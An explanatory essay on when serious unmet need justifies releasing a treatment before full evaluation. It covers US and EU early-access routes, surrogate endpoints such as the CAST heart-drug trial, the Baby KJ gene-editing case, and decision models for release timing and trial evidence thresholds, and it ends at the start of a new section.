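# When an unmet serious need justifies releasing a new technology before full evaluation

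## What full evaluation is, and when medical rules allow less

Regulators in most countries expect evidence that a new medicine works and that its benefits justify its risks before a company may sell it. Full evaluation is the testing that normally comes before general release. For a drug, it means controlled trials that measure survival or other outcomes that patients can feel, and it usually takes years. Early release means making a technology available outside trials before that testing ends. The usual ground for early release is an unmet need, which is a serious problem that no available alternative deals with adequately. An available alternative is an approved or established option that the people affected can actually obtain. Medicine has had written rules for early release since the 1980s. Developers and governments now face a similar question about artificial intelligence, both in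 health services that lack clinicians and with the most capable general-purpose models, but they have far fewer rules.

A boy known publicly as Baby KJ was born with CPS1 deficiency, a very rare genetic disorder in which the liver lacks an enzyme that helps clear ammonia, which poisons the brain, from the blood. Diet and drugs could hold his ammonia down for a time while he grew big enough for a liver transplant, but a crisis might come first. Physicians in Philadelphia offered his parents a gene-editing treatment built for his particular mutation, which no one had ever received. They accepted, and he had the first dose in February 2025, before his first birthday. He later tolerated more protein and went home. Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made his case their example of how to approve treatments for a handful of people, as BioSpace recounts in *New FDA draft guidance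 doubles down on expediting approvals*.

### What a trial establishes

One child's improvement is weak evidence that a treatment works, whether or not it involves gene editing, because patients get better and worse on their own. Doctors also tend to pick fitter patients for a new treatment and then watch them more closely than the rest. A randomised trial assigns people by chance to the new product or to a comparison, such as a placebo or the standard treatment, regardless of their age, money or how ill they are. With enough people, the groups differ on average only in what they receive, so investigators can attribute a difference in outcome to the product.

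Companies test a new drug in phases. Phase 1 tests it in a few dozen people, mainly to find a dose they can tolerate. Phase 2 tests a larger group for early signs of benefit. Phase 3 consists of the large randomised trials, which account for most of the cost.

How big they have to be depends on what they measure. A standard formula puts the number of people per group at roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

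where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that have the outcome, and 7.84 follows from two conventions, a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real effect. Suppose a drug cuts deaths within a year from 10 to 8 per cent. Showing this takes about 3,200 people per group, plus the year of waiting. Suppose instead that what counts is whether a tumour shrinks, and that the drug doubles the share of tumours that do, from 20 to 40 per cent. Then about 80 people per group will do, and scans can settle the matter in months.

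Even if its answer is right, a small trial can miss uncommon injuries. When none of n treated patients suffers a given injury, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If none of 80 treated patients has liver failure, the drug could still cause it in nearly one patient in 25. If none of 3,200 does, the upper bound falls to about one in 1,000.

Congress requires US drugs to have "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (2026) gives the definition as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect claimed on its label. FDA historically took the plural "investigations" to mean two trials. It preferred two because they make a false positive less likely. If a useless drug has a one in 40 chance of passing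 one trial, it has a one in 1,600 chance of passing two independent ones. In 1997 Congress let the agency accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", which can be laboratory or registry data. This evidence is different from the confirmatory trials that follow some early approvals.

How much evidence FDA now expects is disputed. Early in 2026 two of its leaders, who have since left, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial would become the default, and in June the agency issued a revised draft guidance on substantial evidence. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026), reads the draft as a move from two trials towards one, which might mean FDA has to justify any demand for a second. Mondaq reads it more cautiously, finding that it gives the reviewing divisions wide discretion but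 doesn't explicitly endorse a single-trial default. On either reading, "less than full evaluation" is measured against a standard that has been loosening.

### Surrogate endpoints

The tumour shrinkage in the example above is a surrogate endpoint, a measure used in place of the outcome that matters to the patient. People take a cancer drug to live longer or feel better, and the hope is that a smaller tumour on a scan predicts this.

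FDA's guidance *Expedited Programs for Serious Conditions* (2014), which explains most of the US terms, sorts markers by how well they predict benefit. A marker known to predict benefit can support ordinary approval. One that is only "reasonably likely" to do so can support accelerated approval, and one with too little evidence behind it can support neither. Accelerated approval is the US route for approving a drug for a serious condition on a surrogate or intermediate endpoint. It requires a confirmatory trial, usually after approval, to test whether the expected benefit is real. Unlike a surrogate, an intermediate endpoint is an effect that patients feel, but it comes early. FDA's example is a multiple sclerosis drug that cut relapses over about 13 months, when nobody yet knew whether the effect would last.

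A marker that once supported only early approval can later support full approval. FDA once treated short-term suppression of HIV in the blood as reasonably likely to predict less illness and fewer deaths. Later data confirmed this so strongly that short-term suppression can now support full approval in some circumstances. The list of accepted markers is also growing. Mishra (2026), in *US FDA Finally Backs Minimal Residual Disease Endpoint For Accelerated Approval*, reported a January draft that adds a marker for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The marker measures the few cancer cells that remain after treatment.

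The route saves the most time when a disease progresses slowly, which is why it has mostly been used for cancer and HIV. FDA also considers it useful for acute illness when the event that matters is so rare that only a very large trial could detect a change in its rate.

Surrogates can also mislead, as in the classic case of two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide. Cardiologists in the 1980s knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them, reasonably assuming that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this assumption in about 1,500 patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, randomly assigning them to keep taking the drug or to take a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients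 on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The death rate was more than twice as high among patients on the drugs, even though the drugs had suppressed their extra beats.

A marker can accompany a disease without causing the deaths, and a drug can do harm that does not show up in the marker. Both probably happened here, since the extra beats were partly a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs could set off fatal rhythms in such a heart. A larger study that measured only extra beats would not have revealed this. The harm became clear only when deaths were counted and compared with those in a comparison group. Without that comparison, doctors would have blamed the disease, because they expect some heart patients to die.

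### From proof of safety to accelerated approval

The demand for proof of benefit is fairly recent. The US drug law of 1938 required companies to show only that their drugs were safe. Congress added the effectiveness requirement in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. The new requirement did not quite address the problem with thalidomide, which was safety. By the 1980s, people with AIDS could not get most of the drugs in development for them because companies were still running the trials needed to meet this requirement. On 11 October 1988 activists besieged FDA's headquarters to demand faster access. Ten days later the agency published an interim rule on drugs for life-threatening and severely debilitating illnesses. It must have been drafting the rule before the protest, so the protest cannot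 have been the only cause, but the rule accepted much of the activists' case. By FDA's account, the agency recognised that patients and physicians will generally accept greater risks from a treatment when the disease threatens life. Accelerated approval followed in December 1992.

### Serious condition, available therapy, unmet need

The later rules hang on three definitions, all of which FDA set out in its 2014 guidance.

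A condition is serious if it involves illness or disability that has a "substantial impact on day-to-day functioning". Brief illness that resolves on its own usually does not qualify, but persistent or recurrent illness can, even if it is reversible. The decision is a clinical judgement about survival, functioning and the chance that the condition will get worse without treatment. A drug can qualify by treating a serious condition, preventing it, improving its diagnosis or sparing patients a serious side effect of existing treatment.

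FDA normally counts a treatment as available therapy if it is approved in the US for the same use and is relevant to the current standard of care, so an old drug that nobody prescribes any more does not block a new one. It counts unapproved treatments only in exceptional cases, with compelling evidence. FDA assesses which therapies are available at the time of each decision, so a drug that seemed to be the only option when its trials began may have an approved competitor by the time of review.

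FDA's definition of available therapy has no criterion for price or distance from a hospital. A patient who cannot afford the approved drug therefore still has an available therapy in FDA's sense, though not in the ordinary sense. FDA comes closer to the ordinary sense for drugs it approves under restricted distribution, which count as available only if the patients in the new drug's trials are eligible to receive them.

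FDA does not normally count a drug with accelerated approval on a surrogate as available therapy until a trial has verified its benefit, even though doctors are already prescribing it. The benefit may never materialise. If an unverified drug blocked others from the same route and then failed, patients would lose both it and the rivals it had kept out, so the agency prefers to have more than one such drug approved. The drawback is that several drugs can enter the market on the same surrogate while the need stays officially unmet, and if that surrogate is a poor guide to benefit, the error affects all of them.

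FDA defines an unmet medical need broadly, as a condition whose treatment or diagnosis available therapy does not adequately address. A condition with no therapy clearly qualifies. Where therapies exist, a new drug can still meet an unmet need by helping patients who do not respond to them or cannot tolerate them, by affecting a serious outcome that existing drugs do not, or by matching their effect with less toxicity. Even a drug that is only as safe and effective as existing ones can qualify if, for instance, patients are documented to take it more reliably and this is expected to improve outcomes. In diseases where existing drugs stop working over time, a drug with a new mechanism of action may qualify without a demonstrated advantage. FDA also counts the needs of society, such as new antibiotics against resistance that has not yet spread. An unmet need in this sense does not always mean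 that patients have nothing else to try, and arguments that treat the two as equivalent make the need seem more urgent than the definition implies.

### Five routes compared

Five legal routes let patients have a product before full evaluation ends. Emergency use authorisation (EUA) temporarily permits the use of an unapproved medical product in the US during a declared emergency. Expanded access, sometimes called compassionate use, lets doctors treat a patient with an experimental product when the patient has no satisfactory alternative and cannot join a trial. The Right to Try Act of 2018 lets some of the same patients obtain experimental drugs without FDA permission. Conditional marketing authorisation is the European Union's nearest counterpart to US accelerated approval.

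| Route | Need required | Evidence required | Role of alternatives | Duties after release | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval (US) | Serious or life-threatening condition | Substantial evidence of an effect on a surrogate or intermediate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit | Drug must offer a meaningful advantage over available therapy; unverified accelerated approvals do not count as such | Confirmatory trial, with due diligence; progress reports about every 180 days | FDA can withdraw it quickly if the trial fails or the company neglects it; verified benefit makes it an ordinary approval |
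| EUA (US) | Declared emergency, and an agent that can cause serious or life-threatening disease | Reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective"; known and potential benefits outweigh known and potential risks | No adequate, approved and available alternative | Tell staff and recipients about benefits, risks, unknowns and the option to refuse; monitor and report adverse events | The declaration ends or the government revokes the authorisation; patients already on the product may continue if their doctor finds it necessary |
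| Expanded access (US) | Serious or immediately life-threatening disease | Potential benefit justifies potential risk; stronger evidence for larger groups | No comparable or satisfactory alternative; no place in a trial | Informed consent, ethics review, reports to FDA on results and side effects | The agreed treatment ends, FDA halts it, or the drug wins approval |
| Right to Try (US) | Life-threatening disease | A completed phase 1 trial; drug still in active development | Patient has exhausted approved options and cannot join a trial of the drug, as a doctor certifies | Written consent; yearly summary from the manufacturer to FDA | No FDA permission exists to withdraw; eligibility lapses on approval, an FDA hold or the end of development |
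| Conditional authorisation (EU) | Seriously debilitating or life-threatening disease, rare disease, or public health emergency | Positive balance of benefit and risk on incomplete data; company likely to supply the rest | No satisfactory authorised method, or a major therapeutic advantage over it | Specific obligations, such as finishing named trials by set dates | Lapses after a year unless the authorities renew it; complete data make it an ordinary authorisation |

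In the accelerated approval statute, Congress told FDA to consider how severe a condition is, how rare or common it is, and whether patients have other treatments. These are close to the factors that ought to matter, but Congress did not specify whether each should raise or lower the evidence required, or by how much. Severity presumably lowers it. Rarity may lower it too, because trials are harder to fill. The effect of prevalence is less clear, because when a disease is common, more people are waiting for a treatment but more will also take a bad drug. FDA reads the clause as support for its existing flexibility, so reviewers weigh the factors using their own judgement.

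Emergencies have the weakest evidence standard for large-scale release. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*, the Secretary of Health and Human Services must first issue a declaration based on a finding of an actual or potential emergency or a material threat. The Secretary may then authorise a product on the totality of the scientific evidence, including controlled trials "if available". The standard that a product "may be effective" is much lower than substantial evidence, and the Secretary weighs potential as well as known benefits and risks. The condition about alternatives is stricter than in accelerated approval because an adequate approved product that people can get rules out an emergency use authorisation, whereas accelerated approval requires only a meaningful advantage over the existing product. It is looser because "available" has its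 ordinary meaning here, so FDA can treat an approved product as unavailable if stocks cannot meet the emergency.

An EUA does not automatically produce better evidence. For an unapproved product, the Secretary must, as far as practicable, set conditions covering information for patients and the reporting of adverse events. The Secretary may also require the collection and analysis of data on whether the product works, but does not have to. Use under an EUA does not count as a clinical investigation. After a year, the government must explain to the manufacturer in writing what still stands in the way of approval, which is mild pressure compared with a mandatory trial. COVID-19 showed how much depends on whether somebody runs the trials anyway.

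FDA's expanded access rules have the most explicit scale, with more evidence required as the number of patients grows and less when the disease is more severe. A doctor who wants the drug for one patient must judge that its probable risk is no greater than the probable risk from the disease. For a group of intermediate size, the agency wants enough safety evidence to justify a trial in about that many people, and at least preliminary evidence of an effect. For widespread use in a serious disease, it ordinarily expects phase 3 data or compelling phase 2 data. If the disease is immediately life-threatening, more preliminary results may be enough.

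Larger groups call for more caution because any mistake would affect more patients, even though a need that many people share may seem a stronger reason to hurry. People who can get a drug from their doctor also have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. The regulations therefore forbid expanded access that would interfere with the trials needed for approval. Giving one patient access hardly affects a trial, but giving it to ten thousand could mean that nobody ever finds out whether the drug works.

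Right to Try still requires a severe need but drops most of the other conditions. The drug must have completed a phase 1 trial, which shows roughly what dose people can tolerate, but many drugs that get that far turn out not to work. Neither FDA nor an ethics committee has to agree to the treatment. The law has less practical effect than its name suggests because the manufacturer can still refuse and FDA already lets nearly all expanded-access requests go ahead. People disagree less about how desperate a patient must be than about who should decide and whether FDA review protects the patient or merely delays treatment.

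The European rules explicitly require that the benefit to public health of immediate availability outweigh the risk from the missing data. The authorisation lasts only a year at a time and lapses unless the company justifies renewing it. An American accelerated approval may start from much the same evidence, but it stays in force until FDA acts against it.

The EU is also writing a new definition of unmet medical need. According to Sidley's *EU Pharma Package* (2026), a medicine will qualify if it targets a life-threatening or severely debilitating disease and either no treatment for that disease is authorised in the EU or the medicine offers a clinically meaningful improvement on existing ones. A qualifying medicine will get an extra year of protection from generic competitors, but the company must still provide as much evidence as before. The text, published in March 2026, was still provisional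 in May. Formal adoption was expected by the end of the year, followed by a 24-month transition for many provisions. Until regulators have applied the definition to products, nobody can say how much wider or narrower it is than the older concept of a "major therapeutic advantage". Sidley expects that being refused the status could also hurt a company in national price negotiations.

### The 2022 reform and the meaning of "underway"

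Under accelerated approval, a company gets its approval first and must supply the proof afterwards. For a long time this obligation was hard to enforce. FDA could withdraw a drug if the company failed to pursue its confirmatory trial with due diligence, a power that FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence* (2025) traces to the original regulations. But the threat of withdrawal came late and was awkward to carry out when patients were already taking the drug. According to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*, some companies had neither settled a protocol nor enrolled any patients more than a year after approval.

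This can happen without bad faith. Once a drug is on the market, patients can be sure of getting it outside a trial, while a trial might randomly assign them to something else, so few enrol. A company earning revenue from an unverified drug also has little reason to hurry a trial that might end that revenue.

At the end of 2022, Congress allowed FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be underway before approval or within a set time afterwards. FDA may also set enrolment targets, a protocol and milestones, and companies must report progress about every 180 days. If a company fails to meet these conditions, FDA can withdraw approval through an expedited procedure. RAPS's *Accelerated approval* reports that, under the agency's December 2024 draft guidance, FDA would set the conditions no later than the day of approval and would not consider accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory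 trial were infeasible.

Without a definition of "underway", a company could claim that a trial met the requirement when it had barely started. FDA's draft *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) proposes that the trial must have a completion date consistent with diligent conduct, that progress and plans must give sufficient assurance of finishing on time, and that enrolment must have begun. A preliminary stage to find the dose would not count. Companies should propose benchmarks in advance, such as the number of patients recruited or sites open. If they miss them, FDA will consider the reasons and the recovery plan before it decides. If it expects recruitment to collapse after approval, it may require full enrolment beforehand.

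Some trial designs avoid this difficulty. A company can run the confirmatory trial in an earlier stage of the disease, which the approval does not cover and where patients cannot easily get the drug by prescription. Or it can run one randomised trial, seek accelerated approval based on early surrogate results, and continue until the survival results are in. The FDA would count such a trial as underway as long as it is on course to finish in good time. In cancer, the median time from accelerated approval to verified benefit is about three years and falling. That is still a long time to take a toxic drug that may do nothing, and the agency treats toxicity as a reason for particular urgency.

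The draft allows exceptions. A trial cannot start if the drug is for an outbreak that has not happened yet. With appropriate justification, a company may also not have to start a trial beforehand if the drug is for a very small group of patients with high unmet need. Need relaxes the timing of the proof, but the surrogate must still be reasonably likely to predict benefit.

Neither draft was final in spring 2026. FDA's *Accelerated Approval* (2024), the broader of the two, was still labeled "Not for implementation" in April, and FDA's page for the draft on "underway" still had the same label in May. But the powers are already law, so the agency can use them before its guidance is final.

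### Treatments for very few patients

All of this assumes that someone can eventually run a confirmatory trial, which isn't possible for a disease with a dozen known patients or a treatment made for one. Baby KJ's doctors treated him under expanded access, which did not require proof that the treatment worked but also did not grant an approval that would help the next child.

Two FDA officials, Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, proposed a remedy in November 2025. FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) set it out in draft form in February and was still a draft in June. The framework relies on knowledge of the disease's cause instead of a large comparison group. The developer identifies the abnormality behind the disease, shows that the therapy acts on it or on a closely related biological pathway, and confirms that the edit or drug reached its target. Then,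 as FDA explained in its announcement, the developer compares treated patients with well-documented records of how the disease progresses without treatment. For ordinary approval, the treated patients must do better in clinical outcomes, the course of the disease or an established biomarker, and the results must be robust enough to exclude chance.

This can work when the untreated course is grim and predictable. If every known child with a mutation loses the ability to walk by age four, and three treated children can run at six, the difference is hard to explain without the treatment. It works badly for diseases that fluctuate. Arnold & Porter note in *FDA Advances A "Plausible Mechanism" Framework For Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) that Makary and Prasad first called the idea a "pathway", but the draft creates neither a new pathway nor a new standard. Developers still have to show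 substantial evidence, but the draft changes what kind of evidence can qualify.

A second draft, dated 27 October 2026 and open for comment until 27 November, goes further. Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026) describes how one licence could cover many versions of a gene-editing product for diseases that stem from a single faulty gene, provided all versions aim at the same editing outcome. The company would propose limits on how much the components may vary, supported by clinical data and laboratory criteria for safety and activity. In most cases it could then use laboratory tests to add a version for a new mutation, without a new clinical study.

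Each rare disease affects few people, but the total need is large. In FDA's *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (2026), acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas said that nearly 95 per cent of rare disease patients have no approved treatment. He wants a framework fitted to each disease and to the evidence that can be gathered on it. The agency began consulting on one, the Rare Disease Framework Initiative, in October, and the consultation runs until 11 December. Legal 500's *FDA Signals A "Fit-for-Purpose" Era For Rare Disease Developers* (2026) reported that company executives welcomed the talk of flexibility but wanted to see it in actual decisions, and that several leaders wanted rules that would outlast the current administration.

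There are two separate reasons for accepting less evidence. The first is that people die while waiting, which is also true of common diseases and supports releasing a treatment while its trial is still running. The second is that the usual trial is impossible however long anyone waits, so a promise of later proof could not be kept. The October draft mostly addresses the second reason. Its weakness is familiar, because a laboratory test used to predict safety and benefit in a patient is a kind of surrogate. An editing tool could pass every laboratory test and still cut the wrong stretch of DNA in a child's liver. FDA's draft partly allows for this, since the agency expects clinical data for a new version when the link between laboratory and clinical results is not well understood.

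## What decision models say about releasing early or waiting

Congress told FDA to consider a condition's severity and rarity and the available alternatives when it grants accelerated approval, but not how much weight to give each. To use a decision model, someone has to set those weights by estimating what patients could gain and lose and the probability that the product works. Most of these inputs are guesses, and a model can't improve them. But it can show which inputs determine whether the expected benefit of early release exceeds the expected harm, and which only make the possible gains and losses larger.

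### A model with six inputs

Take a drug that has passed its early trials. Regulators can release it now or wait T years for a randomised trial to report. N patients have the disease at any one time, and the drug works with probability p. If it works, each patient gains b healthy years for every year of use. If it doesn't, side effects cost each patient h healthy years for every year of use. (A healthy year is one year of life in full health, or two years at half of it.) Once the trial reports, regulators keep a drug that works and withdraw one that doesn't, so releasing and waiting differ only in what happens before then. Early release may also push the report back by D years, by making the trial harder to fill. The gain from early release over waiting is then

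N·T·[p·b − (1 − p)·h] − N·D·(1 − p)·h

The first term, N·T·[p·b − (1 − p)·h], covers the T years that patients would otherwise have spent waiting. The subtracted term covers the extra years they spend on a useless drug because the trial is late. If the drug works, patients lose nothing here from a late trial, since they are already taking it.

Suppose a drug for 10,000 patients needs a three-year trial and has a 40 per cent chance of working. Each year of use would add half a healthy year if the drug works and take away a tenth of one if it doesn't. The average patient can expect to gain 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 healthy years and lose 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, a net gain of 0.14 for each year of use. Over 30,000 patient-years, early release therefore gains an expected 4,200 healthy years, even though the drug will probably fail. Each year the trial runs late loses an expected 600 of them, because patients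 would keep taking the drug even if it doesn't work, so a seven-year delay would cancel the gain. That is a long delay, but some confirmatory trials have run years late.

If the trial doesn't slip at all, early release is worth it whenever

p > h ÷ (b + h)

In the example, that is about 17 per cent. If the trial is delayed by three years, the drug needs a chance of about 29 per cent.

Severity sets an upper limit on b, because a drug can only give back what the disease takes away. The actual benefit may be much smaller. A drug that adds two weeks of life has a small b however severe the cancer, and it's easy to mistake the severity of a disease for evidence that a drug would help a great deal. Severity also limits h to some extent, because a patient with months to live has fewer healthy years to lose, though a toxic drug can spoil the months that remain.

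The gain or loss from early release is proportional to N. With 100,000 patients instead of 10,000, the gain of 4,200 becomes 42,000, and any loss would also grow tenfold. Changing N alone can't turn a gain into a loss, or a loss into a gain. A need that many people share is therefore a reason to take the decision seriously and to pay for a fast trial, but not in itself a reason to accept weaker evidence. It can even count slightly against early release, because a trial in a common disease enrolls patients faster, which shortens T.

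### When patients already have a treatment

The calculation changes if the same patients already have a treatment worth 0.4 healthy years per year of use and must stop it to take the new drug. If the new drug works, they gain only the difference, so b falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If it doesn't work, they suffer the side effects and also lose the old treatment's benefit, so h rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The balance per patient-year is now 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.26, and early release loses 7,800 healthy years even if it doesn't delay the trial.

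An existing treatment raises the chance of success needed to justify early release from 17 to 83 per cent, even though the new drug, the disease and the evidence are the same. Historical figures for cancer drugs in phase 3 suggest the actual chance is nearer 35 per cent. Nothing else in the model has as large an effect, because an existing treatment changes both b and h in ways that raise the required chance. If patients can take the new drug alongside the old one, they give nothing up, and the required chance returns to about 17 per cent.

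Some patients can't use the alternative because it is too expensive, the clinic is too far away or their bodies don't tolerate it. Suppose this is true of 65 per cent of the 10,000. Early release gives them 2,730 more healthy years in total but takes the same number from the other 35 per cent, so releasing the drug to everyone produces no net gain. Releasing it only to people with no alternative keeps the gain and avoids the loss. This is the best argument for the eligibility conditions in expanded access. It also counts against the FDA's normal practice of treating a therapy as available merely because it has been approved, since a patient who can't afford the approved drug has the same b and h as a patient without one.

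### Harm that outlasts the product

In the model so far, the harm h stops on the day regulators withdraw the drug. But some harms are permanent, such as a destroyed liver or a cut in the wrong stretch of DNA.

If a useless drug also causes lasting injuries that take L healthy years from the average patient, early release loses a further N·(1 − p)·L healthy years. In the first example that is 6,000 × L, which cancels the gain of 4,200 once L reaches 0.7, as it would if one patient in 20 lost 14 healthy years. Fairly modest evidence can exclude a risk of that size, however. If none of 60 treated patients has such an injury, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound at about one in 20. The risk of lasting injury is therefore a strong reason to insist on some safety data before release, but a weaker reason to wait for the full trial. Injuries that appear only after years are harder to deal with, because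 the full trial would probably miss them too.

A release can also be hard to reverse even if the injuries are not. Suppose doctors will keep prescribing the drug for 20 years whatever the trial shows. At 0.14 healthy years per patient-year, releasing it now is worth 28,000 healthy years, but waiting three years for the trial result is worth 34,000 on average. That average combines a 40 per cent chance that the drug works and patients use it for the remaining 17 years with a 60 per cent chance that it doesn't and nobody takes it. The formula gives the same result with D set to 17, since the trial result would not change prescribing in the 17 years after it is reported.

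Economists use the term option value for the value of being able to decide later, with better information. Arrow and Fisher set out the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of building on wild land. They argued that an irreversible project can have a positive expected value and still be a mistake today, because going ahead removes the chance to learn first. If regulators can withdraw the drug after three years, early release yields more healthy years than either of the other policies, 4,200 + 34,000 = 38,200. The power to withdraw is worth 10,200 of those years. The European Union's yearly renewals keep that power easy to use.

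Waiting has option value only if more information is expected and could change the decision, which is seldom true of a treatment made for one child. Waiting also leaves patients who die in the meantime with no options. The formula counts their loss in b, but people who talk about "keeping options open" tend to leave it out.

### How strong the trial result must be

Once a trial has run, regulators face the same balance when they decide how convincing the result must be. The convention for a one-sided test is that a useless drug may have at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that this kind of convention came to medicine from industries such as manufacturing, where rejecting a good product costs money but does not cause deaths. They replaced the convention with a Bayesian calculation, which starts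 from a stated probability that the drug works (the prior) and updates it with the data.

With the letters used above, the expected harm of a trial to current and future patients is

N·(1 − p)·h·α + N·p·b·β + harm during the trial

Here α is the chance that a useless drug passes and β the chance that a working drug fails. During the trial, everyone in the treatment group may be taking something useless and toxic. If the drug works, each extra participant delays it for everybody else. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that for every 1,000 participants per group, this delay does patients 4 per cent of the harm they would suffer if the drug never arrived. They then searched for the trial size and pass mark that minimise the total harm.

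The pass mark applies to a score, z, which is the difference between the two groups divided by its statistical noise. A useless drug scores 0 on average and a working one scores d, where d grows with the square root of the number of patients. The best pass mark is

z* = d/2 − ln(R)/d, with R = p·b ÷ [(1 − p)·h]

If both mistakes are equally bad, R is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the mark is halfway between the two averages. If missing a good drug is worse, the mark moves down.

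Montazerhodjat and Lo set h at 0.07 for every disease, based on US data on harm caused by medical treatment. For b they used the severity of the disease, calculated from deaths and years lived with disability, on a scale where 1 is death. They assumed every drug had even odds of working. For pancreatic cancer, b is 0.71, so R is about 10. With the optimal 1,027 patients per group, d is about 2.8 and the pass mark is about 0.6, instead of the conventional 1.96. A useless drug would pass 27.9 per cent of the time. For prostate cancer, b is only 0.05 and the pass mark is 2.25, which a useless drug would reach 1.2 per cent of the time, so the conventional mark is too lax for that disease.

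The published version of the working paper, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), has slightly different final figures of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

| Disease | US patients (thousands) | Severity | Patients per group | Optimal chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23 | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.86% |
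| Cirrhosis of the liver | 78 | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.64% |
| Lung cancer | 290 | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.56% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 5,145 | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.05% |
| Cardiomyopathy | 416 | 0.17 | 1,853 | 4.86% |
| Respiratory syncytial virus pneumonia | 15 | 0.07 | 1,491 | 4.53% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 32,372 | 0.06 | 2,343 | 1.47% |
| Prostate cancer | 3,710 | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.22% |

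Montazerhodjat and Lo found that above about 200,000 patients, the threshold no longer depends on prevalence. Alzheimer's disease, for example, has twelve times as many patients as cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, but almost the same threshold. The harm from both kinds of mistake grows in proportion to the number of patients, N, so N cancels, just as it had no effect on the sign in the simpler model. N doesn't cancel for small populations, because the people in the trial are then a noticeable share of everyone affected, and protecting them calls for a smaller trial. This is why the pneumonia in the table has three times the threshold of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease at nearly the same severity. Rarity does justify somewhat weaker evidence, but it has much less effect than severity.

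A threshold of 27.9 per cent means that a useless drug has a 27.9 per cent chance of passing. This sounds reckless partly because it is easy to misread as the chance that an approved drug is useless. That chance would be about 22 per cent if the odds were even at the start and the trial almost never missed a working drug. The threshold can also be expressed as a rule that regulators should approve a drug once the chance that it works exceeds h ÷ (b + h), the same break-even as before, which is 9 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 58 per cent for prostate cancer.

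The result depends heavily on two of the inputs, the prior and b. If drugs for pancreatic cancer had a 60 per cent chance of working instead of 50, the optimal threshold would rise from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent. The value of b, the harm to patients from rejecting a working drug, seems too high. The calculation sets it to the whole burden of the disease, which would be right for a cure, but most new cancer drugs fall far short of that. If a working drug relieved a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, b would be about equal to h, and the best threshold in a trial of the same size would be around 8 per cent. That is still three times the convention, so the case for a higher threshold holds, but 27.9 per cent is probably too high.

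### Ten cancer trials

A later application of the method used more realistic benefits. It assumed that a working drug lengthens a late-stage patient's life by 30 per cent, and that a useless one shortens life by two months and stays on the market for ten years before anyone finds out. The prior probability that a drug works was 35 per cent, based on how earlier cancer drugs had done. Researchers then compared the optimal design with those of ten phase 3 trials run by the Alliance for Clinical Trials in Oncology, a US group funded by the National Cancer Institute.

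The largest gap was in glioblastoma, a fast-growing brain cancer. The Alliance had planned a trial with 400 patients and a 5 per cent threshold, already double the usual one because the prognosis is poor. The optimal trial had 104 patients and a threshold of 47.5 per cent, so an ineffective drug would pass almost half the time. The optimal threshold was 31.9 per cent for small-cell lung cancer and 20.4 per cent for metastatic prostate cancer. The existing colon cancer trial was close to optimal, with an ideal threshold of 2.3 per cent against the usual 2.5. For two trials in early prostate cancer, which has over two million patients who live a long time, the optimal thresholds were stricter, at 1.8 and 0.9 per cent.

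The same researchers calculated thresholds for 23 types of late-stage cancer. Expected survival is similar for late-stage lung and pancreatic cancer, at 19 and 16 months, but the threshold is 9.7 per cent for lung cancer and 26.6 per cent for pancreatic cancer. A large part of the reason is probably that lung cancer has almost ten times as many patients, and the model assumes that its trials recruit more than three times as fast. Faster recruitment shortens the wait for better evidence, so it makes sense to ask for more of it. Higher prevalence therefore favours waiting for more evidence, the opposite of what campaigners for early release usually assume.

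The glioblastoma result is sensitive to the assumed chance that the drug is useless. Raising that chance from 65 to 80 per cent cuts the brain cancer threshold from 48 to 19 per cent and increases the trial from 152 to 268 patients. The model also leaves out what drugs cost, so if a useless drug did no harm, most drugs would be approved after hardly any testing. A health service that pays for a useless drug can't spend that money on a useful one, and h should include this loss even when the drug is completely safe.

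Regulators hold a drug for dying patients to the same statistical standard as a treatment for a mild complaint, which is puzzling if the models are even roughly right. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, attribute this to a bias towards avoiding errors of commission. When FDA approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and the agency is blamed, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if it had approved a good drug two years sooner. This explanation is psychologically plausible, but it doesn't show that the standard is wrong, because a strict standard also affects which drugs companies bring to the agency.

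### Weaker products respond to a weaker test

Every calculation so far has treated p as fixed, but p depends on what companies choose to test, and that choice depends partly on the test itself.

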